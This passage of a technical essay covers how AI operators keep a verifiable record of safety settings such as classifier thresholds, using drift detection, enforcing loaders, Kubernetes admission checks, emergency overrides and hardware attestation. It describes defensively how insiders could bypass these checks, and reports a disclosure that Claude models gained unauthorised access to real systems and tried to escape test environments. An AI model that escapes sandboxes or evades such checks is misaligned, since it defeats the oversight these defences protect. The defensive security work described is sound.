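More frequent checks shorten the gaps but can't close them, and they have a cost. Yang and colleagues note that commercial tools which repeatedly scan a whole cloud account can run into the provider's limits on API calls. An event log doesn't have this problem, because an entry for an 8-minute change is still there the next day. But a log has entries only for changes that pass through the system that keeps it, so the operator needs one from every system that can write settings, including flag platforms and prompt tools. The two methods miss different things:

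| What happened | Comparing states | Event logs |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-minute override in a web console | An hourly check usually misses it | The console's log has two entries |
| An edit made directly on one server | Finds it at the next check of that server | Often have no entry |
| A server fell back to an old built-in value | Finds it if the check happens in time | Usually have no entry, since nobody edited anything |
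| An approved change never reached one server | Finds it | May show only that someone sent the change |
| A caller chose a weaker filter in a request header | Finds it only in that request's fingerprint | The request log may show it |

An operator can use each method to find gaps in the other. For every entry in a console or flag log, a program searches for a commit with the same value. An entry without a matching commit is a change missing from the repository, even if someone has since reversed it. For every change in a server's fingerprint, the program searches for an entry or a deployment that explains it. CloudTrail entries can arrive late and out of order, so the program should wait briefly before it reports one as missing.

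New log entries can also trigger a comparison. AWS recommends using CloudTrail's change events for alerts and automatic correction. A program that receives such an event can read the affected setting immediately instead of waiting up to an hour, which makes it much more likely to catch a brief change while it is still live.

A fingerprint change with no explanation in any log may mean that the server used a fallback value, that a log lost an entry, or that someone can write settings through a path missing from the operator's inventory. Unless the value was a fallback, staff should find out how it reached the server before reverting it, because reverting may erase the only trace.

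## Refusing configuration that is not in the record

Comparing the running configuration with the record finds an unrecorded change only after it has taken effect. A server can instead refuse to load any configuration that is not in the record. This works if every setting reaches the server through one program, a loader, that rejects any configuration whose fingerprint the record doesn't allow for that traffic at that time. A value that nobody has committed then can't take effect, so the record includes every configuration that has taken effect.

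This guarantee covers only what passes through the loader. In the earlier example of one reply with four outcomes, a loader would have rejected the 0.95 that an engineer entered in the console, and the threshold would have stayed at 0.80. The loader would not have affected the fallback value of 0.90, which was part of the program, or the flag that skipped the classifier for internal accounts. To cover both, the operator would have to move them into files that the loader checks. In *Deploying Code*, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues call a point that all deployment requests must pass through a "choke point". They advise making the deployment decision there, because an attacker can go around a check made anywhere else.

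The loader must also handle changes to the record. If staff withdraw a configuration at noon, a server that loaded it at 11:00 will keep using it until something makes the server check the record again. One solution is to make each configuration expire after $L$ minutes unless the server renews it, so that a server can use a withdrawn configuration for at most $L$ minutes. With $L=5$ this delay is short, but if the record is unavailable for more than five minutes, configurations start to expire before servers can renew them.

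### Removing people's write access

The simplest way to stop engineers from editing live settings is to take away their permission. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, describe how Google does this. Each production change is made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by an engineer through an audited emergency mechanism. From a sample of incident reports, they estimate that this approach could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in its scope.

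Their case rests partly on the number of people with access. If each of 14 engineers has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one outage is under 1.4%. With 100 such teams, it is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1400}\approx 0.75.$$

The same calculation applies to engineers who forget to commit a change.

Czapiński and Wolafka warn that checking where software came from is not enough, because an engineer can still roll back to an old version with a known security flaw. Google therefore puts a proxy between engineers and the service. The proxy can require a second person's approval before it carries out a request, and it logs each request, who made it, when and why.

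Refusing unrecorded configuration takes a lot of engineering. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues list extensive automation, new safe interfaces and a resilient approval system among the requirements. Each part can also fail during an incident. If the approval service is down, Google's engineers can ask to act alone and give a reason, and this request should alert security staff. If the proxy is down, they can temporarily join a group with direct access. Direct access makes unrecorded changes possible again, so an operator with a similar arrangement should fingerprint every affected server when the access ends.

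### Admission checks in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, changes to stored objects go through a central program called the API server. Before saving a change, the API server can run an admission check, which accepts or rejects requests to create, modify or delete objects. According to the Kubernetes documentation, these checks can't block reads. Programs can therefore still read an unapproved settings object that was in the cluster before the operator switched on the check.

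Sigstore's *Example k8s admission controller for k8s manifest verification* demonstrates a check of this kind on a ConfigMap, an object that holds settings. When a user tries to create an unsigned one, the cluster rejects it with the message "no signature found". Once the user signs the file, the same command works. If the user then tries to change one value on the live cluster, the check rejects the change and shows the signed and requested values side by side.

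The example applies only to groups of objects with a certain label, so anyone who can remove the label can switch off the check. The check also doesn't test whether the signed file is current. To add that test, an operator would need to put a commit identifier in each object and have the check confirm that the commit is the current one.

Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, can exempt individual fields from a signature check. The sample policy in Kyverno's *Verify Manifest Integrity* lets other teams change only the number of copies of a program. However, the sample is set to "Audit", so an operator who copied it unchanged would see violations reported but not blocked.

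A user with enough permissions can get around an ordinary Kubernetes admission check by deleting it, raising a threshold and then putting the check back. This is possible because Kubernetes does not apply the checks to the objects that define them, since a faulty check could otherwise block its own repair. In version 1.36, Kubernetes (2026) let the API server load policies from files on its own disk before it accepts any requests. These policies can forbid changes to the ordinary checks, and nobody can remove them through the API. Kubernetes (2026) moved the feature from alpha to beta in August.

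According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, a policy loaded from disk can't refer to other objects in the cluster. A list of approved fingerprints would therefore have to be in the policy file itself or on a separate server that the check contacts. Each API server also reads its own copy of the policy files. The copies aren't synchronised, although each server publishes a hash that operators can use to compare them. Because these files can also drift, they belong in the signed repository.

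Someone with access to a machine's disk can also introduce configuration that is not in the record. Kubernetes can run a program, called a static Pod, from a description in a file on the machine, and the API server then holds only a copy of that description. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that changes to the copy do not affect the program. The operator therefore also has to control who can write to those disks.

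Admission checks can also block legitimate work. If the program that performs the check fails, Kubernetes by default rejects every request it was supposed to check. The program can also prevent its own recovery by rejecting its own Pods, if they don't meet its rules, when Kubernetes tries to move them to a healthy machine. The Kubernetes documentation recommends exempting the part of the cluster where the program runs, but the operator then needs another way to prevent unrecorded changes there.

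### Servers that verify settings before loading them

Admission checks don't cover values that a running program fetches from a flag platform or a prompt tool. For those, the check has to be in the program. Spradlin and colleagues give three steps for checking software: verify that the statement of its origin is authentic, that the statement applies to this software, and that it meets the policy. Something similar would work for settings. For each approved commit, the operator's build system could issue a signed statement containing the repository, the commit identifier, the fingerprint of the settings and the kinds of traffic they are for. Before using new settings, a server would:

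1. Verify the signature on the statement.
2. Calculate the fingerprint of the settings it received and compare it with the one in the statement.
3. Check that the commit is from the right repository, is no older than the one in force and is allowed for this traffic.
4. Write a log entry and switch to all the new settings at once.

Without the age check in step 3, anyone who could send files to the server could bring back last month's weaker threshold. The check makes anyone who wants to return to old settings commit the old contents again, so the record shows the reversal.

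Google had trouble with a design that kept such statements in a database and looked them up by hash. Many builds produced identical files, and the empty file alone had millions of statements. The system had to search them for one that met the policy, which could take several orders of magnitude longer than the 100-millisecond target. When none did, engineers got an error that none of 497,129 records met the policy, which didn't help them fix anything. Configuration files are likely to have the same problem, since many services may have identical empty override files. Spradlin and colleagues recommend sending the statement with the file it describes.

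Verification adds little delay to users' requests because it happens only when settings load. But settings in a request's header bypass the loader and its checks. The program can ignore such headers or accept only the identifier of a committed configuration. An outsider would also want proof that the server ran these checks, which requires hardware attestation.

### Flags that choose among committed versions

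Operators can keep the speed of feature flags by letting a flag select only configurations that are already in the repository. Cloudflare's *Zone Versioning is now generally available* describes a similar arrangement for the settings of customers' websites. Cloudflare's network already holds each version when a customer promotes it, so one small change switches traffic to it or back. Cloudflare's *Gradual deployments* describes splitting a program's traffic by percentage between uploaded versions. For AI settings, the loader would also need to check that each version came from the signed repository.

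Suppose the repository has versions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and a product manager can switch between them but can't enter 0.95. The repository then contains every configuration that could have been in use, but a complete record also needs the flag platform's log, which shows when each one was in use.

Even if a service refuses configuration that is not in the record, someone could send public traffic to a recorded version without filters that was meant for safety testers. The signed statement should therefore include the permitted kinds of traffic. Also, if the prompt, model and threshold each have their own flag with four committed versions, there are 64 combinations, and reviewers may have considered only a few of them. The operator can avoid this by committing complete configurations, but then every new combination needs its own commit.

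### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has enforced a rule of this kind on Borg, the system that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs (programs) on its clusters. Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB, controls which jobs may start. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes BAB's purpose as limiting what one employee, or someone with a stolen employee account, can do to user data.

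The process starts with the source code. At least one engineer other than the author has to approve a change. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate that lists the sources, the build parameters and the hashes of the results. Each service has its own policy for what may run under its identity, and changing the policy is itself a code change that needs review. By default, the policy has three requirements:

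- Google can trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a specified place in the repository.
- Any configuration supplied at deployment has gone through the same review and submission as code.

Because of the third requirement, an engineer can't start a job with a different command-line value, such as a new threshold, without review.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller queries BAB to check whether the job meets the policy. The controller issues the certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services only after this check. The check applies even if the person has permission to run the service. Google (2019) describes this as a move from trusting an identity, and everyone with the right to use it, to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code.

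BAB blocks non-compliant jobs at deployment and keeps an audit trail of the code and configuration that jobs use. At least once a day, it also checks running jobs against the latest policies. This second mode only notifies the service's owners, so a job that no longer complies can keep running until they act. Kosli, a company that sells compliance software, also lists a mode that audits deployments without blocking them, but Google's 2024 document does not include it.

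In an emergency, a developer can bypass the block by setting a flag and giving a reason. BAB logs the job's details, the reason and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, so there is evidence of what ran even if nobody reviewed it first. It also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The bypass also works when BAB itself has failed.

Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser BAB policy or none, and in rare cases other services can opt out of blocking. For some work, including iterative development of machine-learning code, Google replaces human review with "alternative controls" that it does not describe. The configuration requirement covers settings supplied at deployment, so if a job later fetches a threshold from another system, the operator needs a separate check on that system.

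Google Cloud sells a related product for Kubernetes that, according to Guo's *Deploy only what you trust*, allows only signed and authorised images (packaged programs). A customer that keeps its system prompts outside the image would still need a check on the prompts.

### An emergency override that stays on record

In an emergency, an operator can record a configuration change without waiting for approval. Testing and review take much longer than the commit. Facebook's 2015 configuration system, described earlier, delivered a committed change to hundreds of thousands of servers in about ten seconds. An override tool can therefore commit the emergency value immediately to a branch that the loader accepts for emergency changes.

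The tool should accept requests only from named users, not shared accounts, and each override should cover one field and have an expiry time. Barrett and colleagues recommend logging a specific action, such as pushing a configuration with a certain hash. An entry showing only that someone opened a command line on a server is much less useful, because a knowledgeable insider can easily evade recordings of what they type. Google also attaches a bug, ticket or case number to log entries, which lets a program check whether the stated reason matches the action. For a threshold override, the program could check that the incident was open at the time and involved the service.

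An override might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | An engineer enters 0.60 in place of 0.80, with an incident number and a four-hour limit |
| 02:10 | The tool commits the change and alerts the security team |
| 02:11 | The servers verify the commit and start to use 0.60 |
| 05:40 | The tool reminds the engineer on call that the override is about to expire |
| 05:50 | The engineer extends it to noon, which creates another commit |
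| 09:30 | A second person reviews the incident and approves 0.60 as the normal setting |

The servers should enforce the expiry time themselves, so that an override still ends on time if they lose contact with the tool. When an override that weakens a safeguard expires, the servers should restore the approved value. If the override made the safeguard stricter, the stricter value can stay in force while the tool alerts staff, as with automatic reverting.

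If the repository is unavailable, the tool can store a signed entry on each server and upload it later. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a similar emergency mode in which a proxy keeps its audit logs locally. The central record is incomplete until the upload, and a server that loses its disk before then also loses its copy of the entry.

Reviewers can examine overrides properly only if there are few of them. Spradlin and colleagues want every use of a bypass to raise an alarm and get a quick audit, and they warn that frequent use makes malicious activity hard to pick out. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team review the past week's emergency actions together, because colleagues can recognise unnecessary ones. Google also has a central team look for attacks that cross several teams. If engineers keep using the override for the same task, the normal process probably needs a faster way to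 do it.

### What Cloudflare and Anthropic changed

After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare made configuration changes go through the kind of gradual release it already used for software. Cloudflare concedes in *Code Orange* (2025) that these changes had rarely needed to reach the network almost instantly. In both outages, security controls kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Some internal systems also depended on services that had failed.

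Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had finished the work. Its new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it in stages, monitors the service and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. A package can contain anything from a data file to a single control flag. Most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

Cloudflare also expanded its emergency access, which had been limited to a handful of people and a few tools. It built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and on 7 April more than 200 people practised using them. Wider access makes repairs faster, but it also lets more people bypass the normal process, so logging matters more.

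Cloudflare put its engineering rules into an internal Codex and has AI reviewers check code against them to prevent what it calls drift. It uses the word to mean sliding back into old coding habits, not a difference between recorded and live settings. Its company-wide changelog, which is now mandatory, is closer to a configuration record than the Codex is.

As Cloudflare describes it, Snapstone tests whether a change harms the service, not whether the change is in a signed repository. A raised blocking threshold would probably pass because it causes no errors. An AI operator that adopted gradual rollout would also have to monitor its safeguards, for example by tracking how many replies the classifier checked and what share it blocked. The operator would still need to check the change's signature before the first stage of the rollout.

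Anthropic has announced a more specific control but has not published its design. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without cybersecurity safeguards, and an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new protections, including a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. The company is also building controls on its internal use of models to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than these.

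The system that runs the models could enforce such a control by rejecting an agent's requests unless the required monitors are on or a recorded exemption applies. That rule could also have exposed the flag that exempted contractors' conversations from Anthropic's classifiers, since someone would have had to list that traffic as an exemption. But Anthropic's stated aim covers only accidents. An employee who deliberately weakened the protections could be harder to stop, especially one with permission to edit the list of exemptions.

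Anthropic has also asked outside testers to check the configuration of the test environment before every evaluation. It recommends having the model try to escape the environment beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. This can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to list in the configuration.

### When the check gets in the way

Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* points out that engineers rely on quick configuration changes during incidents, when rebuilding and redeploying a program would take too long. A strict loader could delay the change that stops an attack, or reject a damaged file and leave a server with no settings. This objection is serious, since Cloudflare's difficulties in 2025 show that security controls can prolong an outage. An override that records the change first and gets approval later removes most of the delay, provided the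 repository and signing system are working.

Reviewers can speed up protection by approving stricter settings in advance. The repository might hold one version with a threshold of 0.60 and another that refuses all detailed questions about pathogens, and an on-call engineer could switch to either within seconds. These settings may not stop an attack that nobody foresaw, and they will refuse some harmless requests. They can also fail in untested situations, as Cloudflare's kill switch did in December 2025, so operators should test them regularly on a small share of requests.

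If new settings are invalid, the server can keep the last valid ones. Kubernetes does this with its policy files while the API server is running, and Cloudflare now does it where it can. Users notice nothing, but the old settings may contain the weakness that the new ones were meant to fix. Joyner, McCune and colleagues note in *Design for Recovery* that going back to an earlier software release can likewise reintroduce a vulnerability. An attacker who could block updates could also keep a weak configuration in force, so there should be a limit on how old the settings can get.

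Refusing traffic is the safest way to protect the content of answers, but it is the worst response for people who depend on the service. The Kubernetes API server takes this approach by refusing to start if its policy file is invalid. If the same bad file reaches every server, the whole service can go down, and anyone able to damage that file can cause an outage. Repeated outages would also pressure staff to remove the check.

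Cloudflare sometimes makes the opposite choice. If its bot detector has neither new nor old settings, Cloudflare lets traffic through without a bot score because it considers that much better than taking websites offline. If a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons did the same, it would let every dangerous answer through.

For a safety threshold, a server can reasonably keep the last valid value for a limited time, perhaps an hour, and then switch to a stricter value built into the program. A newly started server has no last valid value, so it should start with the stricter one. It should refuse only the kinds of traffic that have no safe setting. The operator also has to commit and review the built-in value like any other setting, or it will become another out-of-date fallback.

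Introducing the loader gradually reduces the risk that it causes an outage itself. Spradlin and colleagues describe a dry-run mode, in which the system allows every change but reports those it would have blocked. The operator can also use these reports to find paths missing from its inventory. The log has to contain everything needed to repeat each decision later. For Borg, Google's engineers had to combine three logs to repeat decisions, because a job request referred to packages and reserved resources that were described elsewhere.

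## Proving to outsiders what is running with hardware attestation

An operator may run a loader that rejects unrecorded settings, but customers and regulators still have to trust the operator's claim that it does. With remote attestation, a server's processor signs a statement of which software it started, and outsiders can verify the statement without access to the machine. This requires a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of the processor whose contents even the server's administrators should not be able to read or change. Current versions can protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine.

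### What the processor signs

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using attestation for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to them, but an auditor needs to know that it used the approved ones. The check works like this:

1. At launch, the processor hashes the software and settings in the protected area. The result is the measurement.
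2. The auditor sends a random number, called a challenge or nonce.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the challenge. It uses a key that is meant never to leave the chip and that the chip's maker has certified.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificates, looks for the challenge in the report, and compares the measurement with the expected value.

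Without the challenge, an operator could keep presenting an old report. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, found this weakness in a service that summarises WhatsApp messages with a language model. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, designed the service so that its own staff can't read the messages. In the version the auditors first saw, the app accepted reports without a fresh challenge, so an attacker who extracted a server's key once could have impersonated that server from then on. Trail of Bits, the firm that did the audit, says in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that each report now includes a random value that the app sends when it connects.

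The auditor also needs a trustworthy source for the expected value. In Bicakci's design, when the agency adopts its scoring rules, it signs a list of approved fingerprints and puts the list in a public log, so it can't change the list retroactively. An agency that maintains its own list still has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. An AI operator's signed repository could serve as such a list if an outsider holds a copy or a checkpoint.

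### Settings that arrive after launch

The measurement covers only what was in the protected area at launch. If the program later fetches a safety threshold from a configuration service, the measurement is the same whether the threshold is 0.80 or 0.95. Feature flags, prompt-management tools and request headers also deliver settings after launch. An operator could therefore attest every server and still change most of the service's behaviour without affecting any attestation.

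The WhatsApp audit found two cases of this. After the processor had taken its measurement, the confidential virtual machines read configuration files from a disk that the host machine supplied. One file set environment variables for a program with full administrator rights. Hess and colleagues explain that a Meta employee with access to the host could have added `LD_PRELOAD`, a variable that makes a program load extra code, and used that code to copy users' messages into a log without causing the attestation to fail.

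The host also supplied tables that describe the available hardware, and the measurement did not cover these either. An attacker could have forged a table to define a fake device that wrote to the virtual machine's memory as it started.

Meta fixed both problems before launch. According to Trail of Bits, a new bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) verifies the hardware tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement. For the environment variables, Meta restricted the permitted characters and blocked dangerous names such as `LD_PRELOAD`. This stops the attack, but two servers with different permitted values presumably still produce the same measurement. Such a filter would not help detect a changed safety threshold, because a value such as 0.95 would pass it.

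Operators can extend attestation to later settings in three ways:

| Method | What a new threshold requires | What an outsider can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put every setting in the measured image | A new image and a restart | The exact settings at launch | Too slow for frequent changes |
| Add each setting to a hardware register | The loader updates the register | Every setting loaded since the last restart, in order | Misses changes that bypass the loader |
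| Attest a loader that accepts only recorded settings | A signed commit | That the server loads only recorded settings | Doesn't show which recorded setting is in use |

### Putting every setting in the image

In Bicakci's design, the measurement includes the prompt template and the scoring rules. This suits a grant programme, whose rules should stay the same for a whole round. The same design would be awkward for a chat service whose staff adjust thresholds during incidents, because every adjustment would need a new image, a new expected value and a restart. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a boot time of about 18 seconds for a confidential virtual machine. A server that runs a large model also has to reload the weights.

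The image can contain fingerprints of large files instead of the files themselves, and a measured program can compare each file with its fingerprint before using it. An operator could treat a long system prompt the same way, although changing the wording would still require a new image.

### Adding each setting to a register

A trusted platform module is a chip, or a protected program that imitates one, with registers that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which means combining its old value with something new. If $R_{n-1}$ is the old value, $s_n$ the setting that the loader is about to apply and $H$ the hash function, the new value is

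$$R_n = H\big(R_{n-1},\,H(s_n)\big).$$

Suppose a server starts with the register at $R_0$ and loads a threshold of 0.80, then one of 0.70 an hour later. Someone then changes the threshold in the server's memory without using the loader.

| Event | Register | Threshold in use |
|---|---|---|
| The server starts | $R_0$ | None |
| The loader applies 0.80 | $R_1=H(R_0,H(0.80))$ | 0.80 |
| The loader applies 0.70 | $R_2=H(R_1,H(0.70))$ | 0.70 |
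| Someone writes 0.95 into memory | $R_2$ | 0.95 |

When an outsider asks for a report after the second change, the operator supplies a list of the settings loaded (0.80, then 0.70) and a signed report of the register. The outsider starts from $R_0$, applies the formula twice and gets $R_2$, which matches the signed value. If the operator left 0.80 off the list, the calculation would give $H(R_0,H(0.70))$, which doesn't match. Listing the two thresholds in the wrong order would also produce a mismatch. Changing the threshold back to 0.80 would produce a third value, $R_3=H(R_2,H(0.80))$, so the operator couldn't hide the hour at 0.70 that way.

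The change in the last row of the table leaves no trace because only the loader extends the register, and the loader never ran. The list still gives $R_2$ and the processor's signature is genuine, but the service now blocks only replies that score 0.95 or more. Attestation alone can't fix this, so the operator also has to close off the ways of writing to memory, such as debuggers, remote logins and flaws in the program. An outsider can check some of these protections. For example, the WhatsApp app rejects a server whose report shows that the processor allows debugging.

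A restart also erases the register's history. An operator could run with 0.95 for an hour, restart, load 0.80 and 0.70, and then present a valid $R_2$. Only an outsider who had asked for a report during that hour would know about the 0.95. A complete record therefore needs either a report with every connection or an outside log that receives each change before the server uses it.

Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system that measures components as they load. A small monitor runs at the highest of the privilege levels that AMD's processors provide inside a virtual machine, and the AI agents run at the lowest, so they can't tamper with the monitor's registers. The processor measures the monitor at launch, and the monitor measures what loads after it during start-up. Omega also measures the models, adapters (small sets of extra weights) and policies controlling an agent's use of tools that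 load later, when someone first uses an application. It lists these in a signed report with the user's challenge, the input and the result, so the user can check which policy governed a particular request. However, Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured and don't try to defend against someone compromising it later.

### Attesting the loader

The third method is to measure the loader and the public key it uses to check the operator's commits. The measurement then stays the same when the threshold changes, so the outsider needs only one expected value. But if the repository contains thresholds of both 0.60 and 0.80, the outsider still doesn't know which is in use. The loader could show this by including the current commit's identifier in each report.

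This method is only as good as the loader's checks. WhatsApp's service has something similar for its system prompts and model weights, which it loads after launch. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), on a separate audit, describes logs kept by the internet company Cloudflare that contain hashes of the prompts and of the virtual machines' images. The servers check prompts and weights against the logs before use. Hess and colleagues found four faults in these checks and in the related checks on images:

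| Fault | Consequence | Status in the report |
|---|---|---|
| A failed check did not stop the service from starting | A server could run with a prompt or model file that was not in the log | Resolved |
| Nothing checked which log an entry came from | An entry in an unmonitored test log was good enough | Resolved |
| Log entries never expired | An insider could bring back an old image with a known flaw | Resolved |
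| Fingerprints ignored file names | An insider could swap files without changing the fingerprint | Unresolved |

The auditors found the first fault by altering a file and starting the service. The check failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway. Testing the loader with only valid files would not have revealed this. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* requires that if someone tries to modify the confidentiality guarantee, either the system fails closed, meaning that it receives no data, or outsiders can discover the attempt. Here the service kept running, and users could not detect the failed check.

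The fault with file names matters most for a configuration record. The system hashed each file's contents, sorted the hashes by file name, and hashed the sorted list, which did not include the names. Suppose an operator used this method for two thresholds, 0.60 in `biology.txt` and 0.90 in `spam.txt`. An insider could rename the first file `archive.txt` and the second `biology.txt`. The order of the contents would stay the same, and so would the fingerprint, but the service would now use 0.90 for biology. The auditors' example swaps the prompts for long and short conversations.

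Hess and colleagues mark this finding as unresolved, although their report's opening summary lists it as resolved. Meta replies that these files can't contain code that would run on the servers, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. The first point doesn't rule out a swapped prompt, which needs no code. The auditors recommend packaging the files so that the fingerprint covers their names too.

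### Writing to the log before acting

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, present CORDE, a system that forces an AI service to log disclosures of users' data before they happen. For example, if an agent in a trusted execution environment needs to send part of a conversation to a search engine, CORDE first writes the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log in a second trusted execution environment. If the log doesn't confirm the entry, CORDE doesn't send the data.

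A configuration loader could work in the same order by logging a new threshold, waiting for confirmation and only then applying it. A crash before the last step could leave an entry for a change that never took effect, but every applied change would be in the log. This would also solve the restart problem, because the history would no longer depend on the server's register.

CORDE's users can check that they have received the whole log. Each user's entries are numbered consecutively. When a user requests them, the user sends a fresh challenge, and the log service signs it together with the latest entry number. The user then checks that every number from 1 to the latest is present. A deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbers, and an old copy of the log has the wrong challenge.

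The provider could still try to write to one log and show users another. Both logs could run the approved software and pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own key, which the AI service reports to users and can't change while it runs. An outside auditor of a configuration log would also need assurance that the servers write to the log being audited.

Attestation in CORDE covers these settings at startup:

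- the virtual machine's image, and the hashes of the containers (packaged programs) that it may run
- the commands that start the containers, and the storage they can reach
- fingerprints of the model's weights, its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.

The log's public key and the measurements that the two services expect of each other come from outside the image. The programs that handle connections read these values once at startup and check a hash of them before letting any traffic through. A safety threshold that the service fetched later would be neither part of the image nor covered by this check.

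The logging adds little time. The researchers ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated shopping and music apps, with the model Qwen3-32B on an Nvidia H100 processor. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, a difference of 0.44%. Both versions ran in confidential virtual machines, so this figure excludes the overhead of confidential computing. A log entry took 43 milliseconds on average, which would hardly matter for a configuration change. All 13,402 requests that the outside tools received matched an entry in the log.

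Shiina and colleagues trust the chips and their makers, and they don't consider attacks that infer secrets from timing. They also assume that a provider won't do anything that users could later see in the log, such as declaring data in an encrypted form that only the provider can read. If too many of the log's servers crash at once, the log service may lose its keys. Users who then ask for their records get an error, which they can't mistake for a complete log.

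### Linking a reply to an audit

A regulator may also want to know that the model answering the public is the one that passed a safety test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a three-step procedure. First, if the model is too big for the available hardware, a trusted execution environment compresses it and certifies which original it came from. Second, the developer supplies the encrypted model and the auditor supplies the encrypted test. A trusted execution environment runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, test code and data. Third, a public server loads a model, compares its hash with that of the audited model and stops if they differ. Each reply then comes with an attestation that links the model, prompt, reply and audit score.

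The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors and not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models. It was slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of cores without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
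| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio fits the set-up without an enclave. With an enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of GPU inference. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, and CORDE's experiments have since used such a GPU.

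The proof covers the model but not necessarily the rest of the service. If a classifier outside the protected area filters the replies, the operator could raise its threshold the day after the audit, and every attestation would still link to the audit score.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove that a particular guardrail ran on a reply while keeping the agent secret. The measured program contains an open-source guardrail and its configuration. The agent loads afterwards, unmeasured, and all its messages must pass through that program. For each reply, the processor signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply.

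In tests with an agent called OpenClaw, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times. Verification correctly failed every time. Generating replies and running the guardrail took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because Nitro Enclaves keep the whole system in memory.

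The proof doesn't establish that a reply is safe. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of the unsafe content in the researchers' test. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. An agent that can run commands inside the protected area might bypass the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts, which can't run as programs, to be loaded later.

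Attestation leaves larger gaps for a configuration record. The agent's system prompt is among the parts kept secret and unmeasured, so the developer could change it at any time without affecting the proof. Llama Guard 3 also ran on another company's servers. The attested code determined which service to call and what request to send, but that company could have replaced the model without changing the measurement.

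### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When an Apple device sends an AI request to Apple's servers, the device decides which servers can read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design. The device encrypts each request and gives the key only to servers whose attested measurements match a software release in a public log, according to a copy of Apple's post on ComputerBase. If Apple sent a request to a server running unlogged software, that server couldn't decrypt it. Outside researchers can inspect the logged releases and run them in a simulated server on a Mac.

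Apple's staff have no privileged access that would let them bypass the privacy guarantees, even during a serious outage, and they can't give themselves such access by loading more software. This rules out the obvious ways to edit a value in a running server's memory, as well as the kind of emergency login that other operators keep for repairs.

According to Apple's security guide, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that collects companies' policies, attestation covers a server's software and configuration. But the guide's table of contents, also on ConductAtlas, lists separate appendices for a server's configuration parameters and for services whose configuration can change at run time. An auditor would therefore have to find out which group a setting belongs to before relying on the attestation for it. Apple evidently considers configuration a risk, since its rewards for researchers start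 at $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure of data caused by a deployment or configuration problem, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

Apple's system is designed to protect privacy. Apple could loosen a safety threshold without breaking any of its privacy promises, because the change would not expose anyone's data.

### From a measurement back to a commit

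A matching measurement shows that a server started a known image. To learn what the image does, someone has to link it to source code, ideally by rebuilding the code and getting the same hash. Outsiders couldn't do this with WhatsApp's images at the time of the audit. Meta's own controls also had a gap, because someone had compiled the bootloader by hand and put it in internal storage. Hess and colleagues warned that a single developer could change such a file without a second reviewer or any lasting record, and that the altered image would then go into the public log as a legitimate release.

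The auditors recommended tying each image to a single commit that includes all its source material. Meta has since set up automatic builds that verify where each program came from, but the auditors consider the problem only partially resolved because outsiders still can't fully reproduce the images. Any operator that wants to use attestation to support its configuration record likewise needs an expected measurement that can be derived from a particular commit, because otherwise a match provides no information about the settings in the repository.

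### Flaws in the hardware

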